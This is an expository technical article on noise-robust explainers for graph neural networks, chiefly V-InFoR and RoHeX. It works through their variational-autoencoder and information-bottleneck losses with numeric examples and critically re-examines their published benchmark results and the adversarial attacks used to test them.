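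## How do V-InFoR and RoHeX explain a corrupted graph?

V-InFoR trains a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to supply more robust node vectors, and then scores edges with a graph information bottleneck (GIB) objective. PGExplainer and GSAT instead score edges from the predicting GNN's own node vectors, which corruption can shift. RoHeX, published in 2026, also combines a variational autoencoder with a GIB objective, but for graphs with several types of nodes and edges.

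### One molecule, step by step

In the ring of six carbons with a nitro group, a data-entry error could join one of the oxygens to the carbon on the far side of the ring. The molecule would then have ten edges, one of them false.

The encoder is a graph convolutional network with three layers. The first two combine each atom's features with those of its neighbours. The third consists of two parallel convolutions, which give each atom a mean vector $\mu$ and a vector of standard deviations $\sigma$:

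$$H^k = \text{GCN}(H^{k-1}, A), \quad k = 1, 2, \quad H^0 = X$$

$$\mu = \text{GCN}_\mu(H^2, A), \qquad \log\sigma = \text{GCN}_\sigma(H^2, A)$$

Each atom therefore has a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed vector, and V-InFoR samples a vector $z$ from it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, write out the usual way to do this for a related explainer:

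$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. As with the sampled edge weights in GSAT, gradients can pass through the learned $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose the vectors have two entries, and the encoder gives the nitrogen $\mu = (1.0, -0.5)$ and $\sigma = (0.2, 0.4)$. If $\epsilon$ is $(0.5, -1.0)$, the nitrogen's vector is $(1.1, -0.9)$. Let the wrongly bonded oxygen's vector be $(0.8, -0.6)$.

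To score the bond between these two atoms, V-InFoR joins their vectors and passes the four numbers to a small network, $\alpha_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$. The output is the log-odds of keeping the edge, which V-InFoR turns into a random weight close to 0 or 1 by continuous relaxation. With $M_p$ as the matrix of these weights, the sampled subgraph is

$$A_S = M_p \odot A$$

The model being explained, whose weights stay fixed, predicts a label from $A_S$. The GIB loss compares this label with the one the model predicts for the whole corrupted molecule. Multiplying by $A$ restricts the explanation to edges of the corrupted molecule, which include the false bond.

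### The variational autoencoder's loss

An autoencoder compresses its input into vectors and learns by reconstructing the input from them. The variational version assumes that a hidden $z$, drawn from a standard Gaussian $p(z)$, generated each graph with probability $p(G \mid z)$. The encoder has to work backwards and find which values of $z$ could have produced a given graph. That distribution, $p(z \mid G)$, isn't computable, so the encoder's Gaussian $q(z; G)$ approximates it. Wang, Yin and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the two and rearrange it into

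$$\text{KL}[q(z;G)\,\|\,p(z \mid G)] = \mathcal{L}_{VAE} + \log p(G)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(G \mid z)] + \text{KL}[q(z;G)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

The divergence on the left can't be negative, so $\mathcal{L}_{VAE}$ is never below $-\log p(G)$. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{VAE}$ raises the probability that the autoencoder assigns to the graphs in its training data.

V-InFoR computes the reconstruction term, $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(G \mid z)]$, with an inner-product decoder. In its usual form, this decoder predicts an edge between two nodes with probability $\text{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$, so nodes with similar vectors are likely to have an edge. For the nitrogen and the oxygen, the inner product is $1.1 \cdot 0.8 + 0.9 \cdot 0.6 = 1.42$, which gives a probability of 0.81 and a loss of $-\ln 0.81 = 0.22$. Pairs without an edge also contribute to the loss. If these two atoms had no bond,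 the same vectors would give a loss of 1.64.

The other term penalises distributions that differ from the standard Gaussian. For one entry of an atom's vector, it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, in which case the vector carries no information about the atom. The nitrogen's two entries add 2.25 nats. The penalty therefore limits how much information the vectors can carry about the graph.

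V-InFoR minimises the sum $\mathcal{L}_{VAE} + \mathcal{L}_{GIB}$, which has four parts:

| Part of the loss | What lowers it | Effect on a false edge |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Vectors from which the decoder can predict the observed edges | Encourages the vectors to record it |
| Divergence from the Gaussian | Vectors that carry less information | Discourages the vectors from recording it |
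| Prediction | A subgraph that gives the model's original prediction | Raises its score if it supports the prediction |
| Divergence from the edge prior | Edge probabilities close to a preset value, $\pi$ | Pulls its score towards $\pi$ |

The formula does not weight the two losses. As written, the reconstruction term sums over all pairs of nodes (435 for a 30-atom molecule), while the prediction term covers a single label. Unless the code rescales them, the reconstruction term can dominate early training.

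V-InFoR uses the decoder only during training. It explains the input graph directly, without first building a cleaned version, so the autoencoder can help only through the vectors it passes to the edge scorer.

### Minor corruption, severe corruption and the two modules

Wang, Yin and colleagues use a separate module for each kind of corruption. The autoencoder is meant to filter out minor corruption, and the GIB-based generator is meant to include severe corruption in the explanation. In their conference slides, they criticise earlier explainers for assuming that graphs contain no noise.

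V-InFoR's generator has no size or connectivity penalty, because severe corruption may consist of a single atom, a large group or several separate pieces. It has only the compression term, which Wang, Yin and colleagues call the Adaptive Graph Information constraint. By contrast, *HeteroPGExplainer* in the Deep Graph Library (DGL), a software package for GNNs, has both penalties, and by default multiplies the size penalty by 0.01 and the connectivity penalty by 0.0005.

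Calling the prior "adaptive" is generous, because it gives every edge the same probability $\pi$, which the user has to choose. Wang, Yin and colleagues found no clear pattern in which values worked best and concluded that a reasonable choice may depend on the dataset. Still, the prior restricts the explanation less than a limit of ten edges would, because twenty edges can all score highly if they all affect the prediction.

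The roles of the encoder and the generator aren't fully separate. The autoencoder's loss doesn't involve the model being explained, so it can't distinguish between two equally unusual bonds when only one changes the prediction. An encoder that suppressed every unusual edge would also suppress the severe corruption that the generator is supposed to find. Only the prediction term can distinguish edges that change the prediction from those that don't. Joint training lets that term adjust the encoder as well as the edge scorer, which is a good reason not to train the autoencoder separately.

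The generator can sometimes recover an edge that the encoder ignored, because the edge is still in $A$ and the scorer may give it a high probability based on its two endpoints. Minor corruption can enter the explanation the same way.

### Does the encoder filter out noise?

Wang, Yin and colleagues write that variational inference makes the distribution $q(z;G)$ insensitive to minor corruption. Their appendix derives the loss functions but doesn't bound how much adding an edge can change $q(z;G)$, so the claim is empirical.

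All three layers of the encoder use the corrupted adjacency matrix, so in the earlier example of a 30-atom chain, one false bond can change the distributions of 14 atoms. The Mutag model that Wang, Yin and colleagues explain has only two layers and sums its messages without rescaling them by degree, so the same false bond can change only six of its vectors. On Mutag, a false edge can therefore change more of V-InFoR's vectors than of those PGExplainer uses, so V-InFoR can be more robust only if its vectors change less or its scorer is less sensitive to the change.

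The reconstruction term also works against filtering. Suppose the carbon on the far side of the ring has the vector $(-0.5, 0.7)$. Its inner product with the oxygen's vector is −0.82, so the decoder gives a bond between them a probability of 0.31. In the correct molecule, this pair would add 0.37 to the loss, and training would push the two vectors further apart. In the corrupted molecule, which contains a false bond between them, the pair adds 1.19, and training pulls the vectors together, making the decoder more likely to predict that bond.

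The Gaussian penalty pushes in the opposite direction, but in the ideal case it may only offset the gain in reconstruction. For example, a false edge might appear in 10% of graphs, with nothing else in the graph to predict it. If the vectors ignore the edge, the decoder can do no better than give it a probability of 0.1 every time, and the average reconstruction loss is 0.325 nats. If the vectors record the edge perfectly, that loss disappears. But the Gaussian penalty, averaged over graphs, is at least as large as the mutual information between graphs and vectors, so it rises by at least 0.325 nats. Recording the edge is therefore never better than ignoring it, but it can be equally good. A larger weight on the penalty would favour ignoring the edge, as would vectors too short to record every irregular edge.

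Sampling gives a better argument for robustness. Suppose corruption moves the mean of one entry by $\delta$ and leaves its standard deviation at $\sigma$. If a score between 0 and 1 depends on that entry, its average over many samples can change by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.1 can change the average score by no more than 0.08, but for a shift of 1 the limit is 0.68. The samples overlap so much after a small shift that the scorer can hardly react to it.

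This protection has two weaknesses. First, V-InFoR does not limit $\delta$, and its reconstruction term favours a small $\sigma$ because random variation in the vectors worsens the decoder's predictions. Second, the bound applies to an average over samples, so an explanation from a single sample can vary between runs even on an unchanged graph.

### When many graphs share the same corruption

In their equations, Wang, Yin and colleagues give every node of every graph its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, although they describe these statistics as shared by all the observed graphs. The graphs share only the encoder's weights, which training adjusts to patterns that recur across the dataset.

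Some evidence suggests that training an explainer on many graphs makes its explanations more stable. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares explanations before and after random changes to node features and edges that preserve the prediction. PGExplainer was generally more stable than GNNExplainer in this test, which the paper attributes to PGExplainer's training on all the graphs. The paper also proposes a noise-robust explainer, so V-InFoR was not the first, contrary to the claim by Wang, Yin and colleagues, though it appears to be the first to treat severe corruption separately.

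But a recurring pattern can also be an error. Random flips differ from graph to graph, so the encoder can't learn them, whereas it can learn a systematic error. Suppose a faulty file converter adds the same false bond to 95% of the molecules that contain a nitro group. An encoder that recognises nitro groups can predict this bond at an average loss of only 0.20 nats. The correct molecules become the exceptions, with a loss of 3.00 nats each. If the false bond doesn't affect the model's predictions, V-InFoR should filter it out as minor corruption, but the autoencoder has learned to treat it as ordinary chemistry.

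A deliberate attack could have the same effect if an attacker repeatedly exploits the same weakness in a model. The risk depends on the training data. Wang, Yin and colleagues train the autoencoder on "observed graphs", which they treat as containing minor corruption. Training on clean graphs would prevent the encoder from learning the error, but corrupted graphs would then be out-of-distribution, and the encoder's vectors for them might mean little.

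*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* uses a different source of shared information, the regions of vector space in which the trained GNN predicts each class. These regions are fixed after training, so later corruption of the graphs cannot change them, even if it recurs.

### Node features and other tasks

V-InFoR addresses only corrupted edges, and Wang, Yin and colleagues say it can't be applied directly to graphs with corrupted node features. Its encoder takes node features as input, but its decoder reconstructs only edges, so the autoencoder's weak pressure towards common patterns doesn't apply directly to features. Standard explainers also handle feature noise poorly. *HiSE* (2026), which introduces an explainer for graphs with several types of nodes, reports a test in which GNNExplainer often selected more artificial noise features than a random choice did.

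Wang, Yin and colleagues tested V-InFoR only on classifying whole graphs. They expect it to work for node classification "with little modification" and consider link prediction harder, because few explanation methods exist for it. Node classification needs at least one change, because V-InFoR scores an edge from its two endpoints alone and would give the same edge scores whichever node's classification it was explaining. V-InFoR could add the target node's vector to the scorer's input, as PGExplainer does, but false edges near the target could then affect its scores, as they can PGExplainer's.

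### How typed graphs magnify a false edge

*Towards Robust Heterogeneous Graph Explanations under Structural Perturbations* (Lu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoHeX for heterogeneous graphs, which have more than one type of node or edge. In a publication database, for example, the nodes are authors, papers and venues, and the edges mean "wrote", "cites" or "appeared in". RoHeX's design is based on a theoretical analysis of how different GNN architectures for such graphs amplify structural perturbations during message passing.

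Some of these architectures follow meta-paths, which are fixed sequences of types. The meta-path paper–author–paper makes two papers neighbours if they share an author. Suppose a paper has one author, who wrote four other papers, and someone adds a false link to an author with 96 other papers. The paper's meta-path neighbours increase from 4 to 100. If the model weights them equally, 96% of the message comes from the falsely linked author's papers. A network that first averaged over each author's papers and then over the two authors would limit that share to half.

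*Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* gives this enlargement as one reason a single false edge to a hub, a node with very many links, easily fools these models. Another reason is soft attention, which learns a weight for each neighbour but keeps every weight positive. Even if each of the 96 false neighbours had only a quarter of the weight of a genuine one, together they would still supply 86% of the message.

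Other architectures process each relation, or edge type, separately, so a false edge affects them most when its type is rare. If a paper has 20 citation links and one author, a false author would be one of 22 links, but it would contribute half of the authorship message in a model that averages within each relation.

A post-hoc explainer has to explain a model whose evidence may have changed this much. If it also uses the model's node vectors to score edges, the enlarged change affects those scores.

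### Denoising in RoHeX

RoHeX replaces V-InFoR's autoencoder with what Lu and colleagues describe as denoising variational inference, which filters out noisy structures and learns robust latent vectors. Denoising usually means training a network to recover a graph from deliberately corrupted copies of it. Predicting an artificially added edge then raises the loss, whereas V-InFoR's training rewards its encoder for reproducing false edges.

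Chen, He and colleagues' ICExplainer is a recent example of an explainer that combines variational inference with denoising. It looks for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to a graph that changes the prediction, and tries to keep the altered graph similar to real data. A diffusion process randomly changes edges over $T$ steps until the graph is close to pure noise, and a denoising network learns to predict the clean graph from these noisy copies. The network also receives the latent vectors $Z$ from a variational encoder like V-InFoR's. In the training loss, step $t$ has the weight

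$$1 - 2\bar{\beta}_t + \frac{1}{T}$$

where $\bar{\beta}_t$ is the probability that an edge's state has changed by that step. The weight falls from just over 1 for an almost clean copy to $1/T$ when the probability reaches 0.5. The network's output is a probability for every pair of nodes, so ICExplainer can add missing edges, which V-InFoR can't.

This kind of denoising protects against the noise that training adds. Training uses the user's graph as the clean target, so any false edges already in it count as correct. In ICExplainer, the variational encoder also still learns to reconstruct the input graph, so the vectors that guide the denoising network can carry the original corruption.

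### Edge types in the explanation

V-InFoR's decoder is poorly suited to heterogeneous graphs. It uses an inner product, which predicts edges between similar nodes, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *NoiseHGNN* that similar nodes in heterogeneous graphs usually have no direct link. For example, two papers by the same author may have nearly identical vectors. The inner product of identical vectors can't be negative, so the decoder gives a link between the papers a probability of at least 0.5, even if the graph has no paper-to-paper edge type. The inner product also gives only one number per pair of nodes, so the decoder can't distinguish a "wrote" edge from a "reviewed" edge.

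According to *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026), ignoring the types and running a standard explainer on the result causes further problems. Edges from different meta-paths become indistinguishable. Removing one shared edge can disrupt several meta-paths, so the effect on the prediction doesn't show which of them mattered. When the model combines its meta-paths, their contributions can cancel out in the output, which makes an important meta-path look irrelevant.

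RoHeX therefore includes the relations when it generates the explanation, and it selects the subgraph with a GIB objective. V-InFoR's scorer uses only the vectors of the two endpoints, so it would give a "wrote" edge and a "reviewed" edge between the same two nodes the same probability. A relation-aware scorer can keep one and drop the other. Lu and colleagues aim for explanations that are faithful to the model, compact and stable.

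*Heterogeneous Graph Information Bottleneck* (2021) had earlier applied the information bottleneck to heterogeneous graphs, but to learn node vectors without labels rather than to explain predictions. The method splits a heterogeneous graph into several single-type networks, keeps the information they share and discards what is specific to one of them. This would remove the effect of a false edge that appears in only one network, but it would also remove genuine evidence found only there. An explainer needs to keep that evidence if the model relies on it.

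Edge types don't show which edges are false. If the prolific author's papers support the model's prediction, a GIB objective will tend to keep the false link, and the explanation will be faithful to the model but wrong about who wrote the paper.

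## How well do information-bottleneck explainers hold up?

V-InFoR had the highest $F_{NS}$ of seven explainers in every comparison its designers tabulated. However, they tested it only on random noise and on an attack against the model's prediction. When a different group attacked the explanation itself, changing two of the graph's edges replaced 48% to 84% of the edges in V-InFoR's explanations, depending on the dataset.

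### Scores on corrupted graphs

Wang, Yin and colleagues compared V-InFoR with the six standard explainers on BA-3Motifs, Mutag and two larger datasets, Ogbg-molhiv and Ogbg-ppa. Ogbg-molhiv contains 41,127 molecules, and the model predicts whether each one stops HIV from replicating. Ogbg-ppa contains 158,100 networks of associated proteins, with an average of 243 nodes and 2,266 edges, and the model predicts which of 37 groups of species each network comes from. They ran the GRABNEL attack only on BA-3Motifs and Mutag because it needs too much computation for the larger datasets.

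| Dataset | Corruption | Best baseline | Its $F_{NS}$ | V-InFoR's $F_{NS}$ | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-3Motifs | 20% noise | Integrated Gradients | 0.4222 | 0.4610 | 9.19% |
| Mutag | 20% noise | ReFine | 0.2207 | 0.2852 | 29.23% |
| Ogbg-molhiv | 20% noise | PGExplainer | 0.2198 | 0.2542 | 15.65% |
| Ogbg-ppa | 20% noise | ReFine | 0.5200 | 0.5680 | 9.23% |
| BA-3Motifs | GRABNEL, 5% | Integrated Gradients | 0.5582 | 0.6157 | 10.30% |
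| Mutag | GRABNEL, 5% | PGExplainer | 0.4986 | 0.5466 | 9.63% |
| BA-3Motifs | GRABNEL, 10% | PGExplainer | 0.4291 | 0.4890 | 13.96% |
| Mutag | GRABNEL, 10% | PGExplainer | 0.4904 | 0.5427 | 10.66% |

V-InFoR's 29% gain on noisy Mutag graphs looks much larger than its other gains mainly because the baseline score is so low. Its absolute lead is 0.06 on Mutag and 0.05 on Ogbg-ppa, where the relative gain is only 9%.

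Under noise, V-InFoR improves on the baselines almost entirely in necessity. Its sufficiency score is at most 1.7% above the best baseline's. On Mutag, its necessity score is 0.170, against 0.126 for ReFine. Removing V-InFoR's explanatory subgraph changed the model's prediction for about 85 of the 500 test molecules, while removing ReFine's changed it for about 63. Even with V-InFoR, the prediction stayed the same for about 83% of the molecules.

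V-InFoR's lead is least certain on BA-3Motifs under noise. Its necessity score is 0.302, compared with 0.280 for Integrated Gradients, a difference of about nine graphs out of 400. The standard error of a proportion near 0.3 on 400 graphs is 0.023, about as large as the gap. The comparison would be more precise than this suggests if every explainer were given the same corrupted graphs, but the results don't include standard deviations.

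That row also contains an error. V-InFoR's printed scores of 0.8820 for sufficiency and 0.3021 for necessity have a harmonic mean of 0.450, but the printed mean is 0.461. With 0.450, the gain over Integrated Gradients would be 6.6% instead of 9.19%. The six baselines' printed means on the same dataset match their sufficiency and necessity scores, so one of V-InFoR's three numbers is probably a misprint.

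Still, V-InFoR came first on sufficiency, necessity and $F_{NS}$ in all eight rows of the table. Its lead is small, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

GRABNEL was a milder test on Mutag than the same amount of random noise. With a 10% budget, it can change about three bonds in an average molecule. Under GRABNEL, the baselines' scores fell only slightly, and V-InFoR's rose by 0.01. Random noise at the same rate lowered the six baselines' scores by 0.15 to 0.20 and V-InFoR's by 0.12.

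### How much of the lead comes from robustness

An explainer can score higher on corrupted graphs because corruption affects it less, or because it already scored higher on clean ones. Wang, Yin and colleagues list in an appendix how much the scores fall under corruption, which makes it possible to separate the two causes. The table compares V-InFoR with the best baseline at 20% noise. As before, each clean score is the noisy score plus the fall.

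| Dataset | Explainer | Clean | With noise | Fall | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-3Motifs | V-InFoR | 0.614 | 0.461 | 0.153 | 25% |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.599 | 0.422 | 0.177 | 30% |
| Mutag | V-InFoR | 0.526 | 0.285 | 0.240 | 46% |
| | ReFine | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.287 | 56% |
| Ogbg-molhiv | V-InFoR | 0.304 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 16% |
| | PGExplainer | 0.272 | 0.220 | 0.052 | 19% |
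| Ogbg-ppa | V-InFoR | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.033 | 5% |
| | ReFine | 0.606 | 0.520 | 0.086 | 14% |

On Mutag, V-InFoR scored 0.018 higher than ReFine without added noise. With noise, its score fell by 0.046 less than ReFine's, which widened its lead to 0.064. V-InFoR was therefore more robust than ReFine, but still not very robust, since it lost nearly half its score. At 30% noise it lost two thirds, and PGExplainer's score fell slightly less than V-InFoR's at both 25% and 30%.

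The best evidence of robustness comes from Ogbg-molhiv and Ogbg-ppa, where V-InFoR's score fell less than any baseline's at all six noise levels, from 5% to 30%. At 30% noise, its score had fallen by 0.086 on Ogbg-molhiv, compared with 0.140 to 0.231 for the baselines. On Ogbg-ppa, it had fallen by 0.049, compared with 0.096 to 0.239 for the baselines.

V-InFoR was not clearly the best explainer on the clean versions of these two datasets. ReFine's clean score works out at 0.316 on Ogbg-molhiv, against V-InFoR's 0.304, and ReFine was also slightly ahead on Ogbg-ppa. Differences this small mean little, but they suggest that V-InFoR leads ReFine under noise because its score drops less, not because it starts higher. Wang, Yin and colleagues' claim that V-InFoR performs best even without noise refers only to BA-3Motifs and Mutag.

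The results on BA-3Motifs are less favourable to V-InFoR. The drop in its score ranked between third and fifth smallest among the seven explainers, depending on the amount of noise. At 20% noise it ranked fourth, behind GradCAM, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Ranking by absolute drops is somewhat unfair to V-InFoR, because an explainer with a high clean score has further to fall. As a share of the clean score, V-InFoR's loss of 25% was the second smallest, after GradCAM's 22%. V-InFoR still scored higher than GradCAM under noise (0.46 against 0.40), so it would be the better choice of the two for noisy graphs of this kind.

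Under GRABNEL, V-InFoR's score on Mutag rose slightly at every budget from 2.5% to 10%. On BA-3Motifs, it held up well at budgets below 10%, losing only 0.024 at 7.5%, less than half as much as any baseline. At 10%, however, it lost 0.128, more than PGExplainer's 0.086. V-InFoR may therefore be robust only up to some level of corruption, beyond which its score drops quickly.

### Conclusions that the results don't support

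Wang, Yin and colleagues draw several conclusions from these experiments that conflict with their own numbers. The most important is about the type of input an explainer uses, which is part of their case for a separate encoder. They write that explainers based on raw features do poorly on small and medium-sized graphs because corruption affects raw features more easily there. They count GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer among these explainers.

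This is true of Mutag and Ogbg-molhiv, where the two best baselines are PGExplainer and ReFine, which use latent node vectors. On BA-3Motifs the order is almost reversed, with Integrated Gradients and GradCAM the two best baselines and PGExplainer the worst. But GradCAM doesn't fit the grouping, because it computes its scores from the vectors in the model's last layer.

They make the opposite claim for large graphs, saying that PGExplainer and ReFine explain Ogbg-ppa poorly because latent vectors are harder to learn on graphs that size. PGExplainer has the lowest score on that dataset, but ReFine has the highest of the six baselines. The type of input alone evidently doesn't determine how well an explainer handles noise.

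Wang, Yin and colleagues also misreport V-InFoR's gain on Mutag under GRABNEL as 13.96% when comparing it with the 29.23% gain there under random noise. The 13.96% is the gain on BA-3Motifs, and the correct figure for Mutag is 10.66%. The error doesn't weaken their argument that V-InFoR gains less under attack than under noise, since the true difference is larger. They also write that the attack degraded every baseline on Mutag, but PGExplainer improved by 0.005 at a 5% budget and by 0.003 at 7.5%.

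The V-InFoR paper attributes the larger relative gains on molecules to their more irregular corruption, which suits an explainer without constraints on size or connectivity. But the experiments flipped edges at random in every dataset and didn't measure irregularity in any. V-InFoR also lost the least on Ogbg-ppa, which the paper considers one of the less irregular datasets. Differences in the baselines' scores account for much of the pattern, as the comparison between Mutag and Ogbg-ppa showed.

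### Which module helps

Wang, Yin and colleagues built three reduced versions of V-InFoR to find out what each part contributes. One drops the variational encoder and scores edges using the vectors from the GNN being explained. Another keeps the encoder but replaces the GIB objective with the older combination of mutual information and a sparsity penalty. The last makes both changes, which brings it close to PGExplainer's design.

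All three versions did worse than the full explainer, and the one with both changes did worst. Replacing the GIB objective hurt performance more than dropping the encoder in every case. This fits the doubts about how much noise the encoder can filter out.

Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude from this order that severe corruption affects explainers more than minor corruption. This assumes that the encoder handles only minor corruption and the GIB objective only severe corruption. The same order would result if the GIB objective also helped on clean graphs or graphs with minor corruption. Testing each version separately on graphs whose prediction changed and graphs whose prediction didn't would show whether the conclusion holds.

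It is also unclear which part of the GIB objective helps. V-InFoR's scores changed little when Wang, Yin and colleagues varied $\beta$, the weight on compression. They take this as evidence that the constraint adapts to the data, but it could also mean that compression contributes little over the range they tried. The reduced version of V-InFoR removes the compression term but also brings back a sparsity penalty, so the penalty may be lowering its score. Testing a version with neither would show whether compression helps.

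### Attacks on GSAT's explanations

GRABNEL doesn't target explanations, but Li, Pang and colleagues attacked those of GSAT, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer in their 2024 study. GSAT uses the same kind of edge penalty as V-InFoR but has no variational encoder. The table gives the share of explanatory edges replaced.

| Dataset | Edges changed | GNNExplainer, random | GNNExplainer, targeted | GSAT, random | GSAT, targeted |
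|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 2 | 34.6% | 64.8% | 26.1% | 69.9% |
| Reddit | 2 | 33.3% | 48.1% | 26.8% | 57.4% |
| Amazon products | 10 | 21.1% | 42.2% | 11.9% | 31.9% |

The Reddit dataset contains 2,000 discussion threads, in which the nodes are users and the edges are interactions between them. Li, Pang and colleagues tested 40 graphs and took the top ten edges as the explanation, as they did with Mutag.

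When the graph was changed at random, GSAT's explanations lost fewer edges than GNNExplainer's on all three datasets. GNNExplainer's variation between runs may account for part of the difference, but GSAT also did better than PGExplainer on Mutag. Under targeted changes, GSAT lost more edges than GNNExplainer on Mutag and Reddit. On the Amazon network it lost fewer, at 32%, compared with 42% for GNNExplainer and 36% for PGExplainer.

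GSAT's robustness to random noise is a poor guide to its robustness against an attacker. On Mutag, targeted changes to the graph replaced 44 percentage points more of the edges in GSAT's explanations than random changes did, a wider gap than for either of the other two explainers. The attacker doesn't need to know GSAT's exact loss. With a generic substitute, the attack still replaced 47.5% of these edges, 21 points more than random changes did. This gap was far wider than for the other two explainers.

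Some of the replaced edges may not have mattered. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group fill only two of the ten places in a Mutag explanation, so irrelevant edges may fill many of the others. Because GSAT's penalty gives irrelevant edges nearly equal scores, an attack could swap most of them while the nitro group stays in the explanation. The share of replaced edges counts all ten equally, so it could be the same whether the important bonds stay or disappear.

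### An attack on V-InFoR's explanations

V-InFoR predates this attack. Li, Pang and colleagues tested it against the attack in 2025, when they introduced XGNNCert. They used three synthetic datasets, in which a house, diamond or wheel motif determines the label, and two molecular ones, Benzene and FC. The attacker could change two edges outside the original explanation. The table also gives explanation accuracy, which is the share of an explainer's chosen edges that belong to the ground truth, and includes the same study's PGExplainer results on clean graphs for comparison.

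| Dataset | V-InFoR's edges replaced | V-InFoR's accuracy | PGExplainer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 48.4% | 0.693 | 0.740 |
| Diamond | 73.1% | 0.419 | 0.745 |
| Wheel | 65.4% | 0.439 | 0.629 |
| Benzene | 83.8% | 0.345 | 0.552 |
| FC | 63.2% | 0.217 | 0.531 |

These attacks keep the predicted label, so V-InFoR is supposed to filter them out as minor corruption, but between half and five sixths of its explanation changed. That range includes the 64.8% for PGExplainer on Mutag. Because the datasets differ, V-InFoR could still be more robust than PGExplainer, but these results give no sign of it. XGNNCert lost at most 7.4% of its explanation edges in the same test.

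Unimportant edges explain the changes under attack less convincingly here than they did for GSAT. Li, Pang and colleagues set the number of explanatory edges to the size of the ground truth (five for the house graphs), so an accurate explanation would have no room for unrelated edges. However, V-InFoR's explanations weren't very accurate even before the attack. Only about a third of the edges it chose on Benzene belonged to the ground truth, so many of the edges the attack replaced there were probably already wrong.

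V-InFoR's low accuracy is a separate problem. It scored below PGExplainer, ReFine and GSAT on all five datasets, although its designers, Wang, Yin and colleagues, had found it the best explainer on clean BA-3Motifs and Mutag graphs. They used different measures, reporting only sufficiency, necessity and $F_{NS}$. They could also have measured accuracy on BA-3Motifs, since the correct motif is known for every graph. They show two example graphs, one with minor and one with severe corruption, on which V-InFoR highlights the right motif and five baselines don't, but two examples can't establish how often that happens.

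One reason for caution about the 2025 test is that Li, Pang and colleagues designed both the attack and the rival method, and had less reason to tune V-InFoR than their own explainer. Their comparison also leaves out undefended explainers and random changes to the graph, so it doesn't show how much of the damage V-InFoR prevented or how much of it came from the attack's targeting. V-InFoR's random sampling could also account for some of the replaced edges. XGNNCert's accuracy on the house graphs is listed as 0.740, but the paper's main results give 0.725 under the default settings, so small differences in accuracy deserve little weight.

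These caveats leave the exact size of the weakness uncertain, but a fall of 84% is still far from robust. Li, Pang and colleagues suggest that V-InFoR failed because it "constrains the attack capability", but V-InFoR puts no limit on what an attacker may do. More likely, it failed because nothing bounds how far a well-chosen edge can move the encoder's vectors.

This seems to be the only published test of V-InFoR by a separate group under an attack on explanations. It uses different datasets and scores from the original experiments, so it doesn't replicate them. Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the comparison under 20% noise.

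### Bottlenecks in GNN classifiers

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that a bottleneck on node vectors gives only partial protection against false edges, though they studied predictions, not explanations. In *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy*, they added the ordinary information bottleneck objective to a graph convolutional network and trained it to classify papers in two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. Two attacks altered the graphs before training. Metattack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph, while Nettack targets particular nodes.

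| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | After Metattack | After Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Without bottleneck | 73.2% | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| | With bottleneck | 73.1% | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Citeseer | Without bottleneck | 72.1% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| | With bottleneck | 71.5% | 66.8% | 63.1% |

The bottleneck prevented about 40% of the loss from Metattack on both datasets, but less than a fifth of the loss from Nettack. On Cora, the model still lost 15 percentage points under Nettack. Dai and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which mixes information from a false neighbour into a node's vector before the bottleneck can compress it.

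V-InFoR's encoder is also a graph convolutional network followed by a Gaussian bottleneck, so it probably has a similar weakness. Its reconstruction loss may worsen that weakness, but its penalty on the selected edges, which the 2023 model lacked, may reduce it.

Dai and colleagues addressed the problem by compressing the neighbours separately from the node's own features. A small network computes the probability of keeping each neighbour, using only the features of the two nodes. A false edge elsewhere in the graph can't alter those features, so it can't shift the probability the way it shifts scores computed from message-passing vectors. They also added a training signal for dropping neighbours whose features seem unrelated to the node's own.

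This approach suits citation networks, where the text of two papers is good evidence of whether one would cite the other. It would help less with molecules if the features contained only the type of atom. A false carbon–oxygen bond would then have the same features as a genuine one, and the network would have to give both the same probability.

*Robust Heterogeneous Graph Classification for Molecular Property Prediction with Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies the idea to molecular classifiers, combining GSAT's random edge selection with a criterion that removes information unrelated to the label. On three molecular benchmarks, the method improved accuracy by an average of 5.06% under three kinds of attack. Like the 2023 result, this concerns a model's predictions, not post-hoc explanations.

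### RoHeX on heterogeneous graphs

Lu and colleagues tested RoHeX on several real heterogeneous graphs and report that it consistently did better than the leading existing explainers, with higher fidelity (how well the explanation accounts for the model's prediction) and greater robustness to structural perturbations. Treating these as separate results improves on V-InFoR's main comparison, in which a higher $F_{NS}$ could reflect an improvement in either.

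The RoHeX results can't show whether it is more robust than V-InFoR on molecules or other graphs with a single type of node and edge. Part of RoHeX's advantage should come from using relation types, which those graphs don't have. Testing its denoising encoder and its use of relations separately would show which of them makes explanations more stable.

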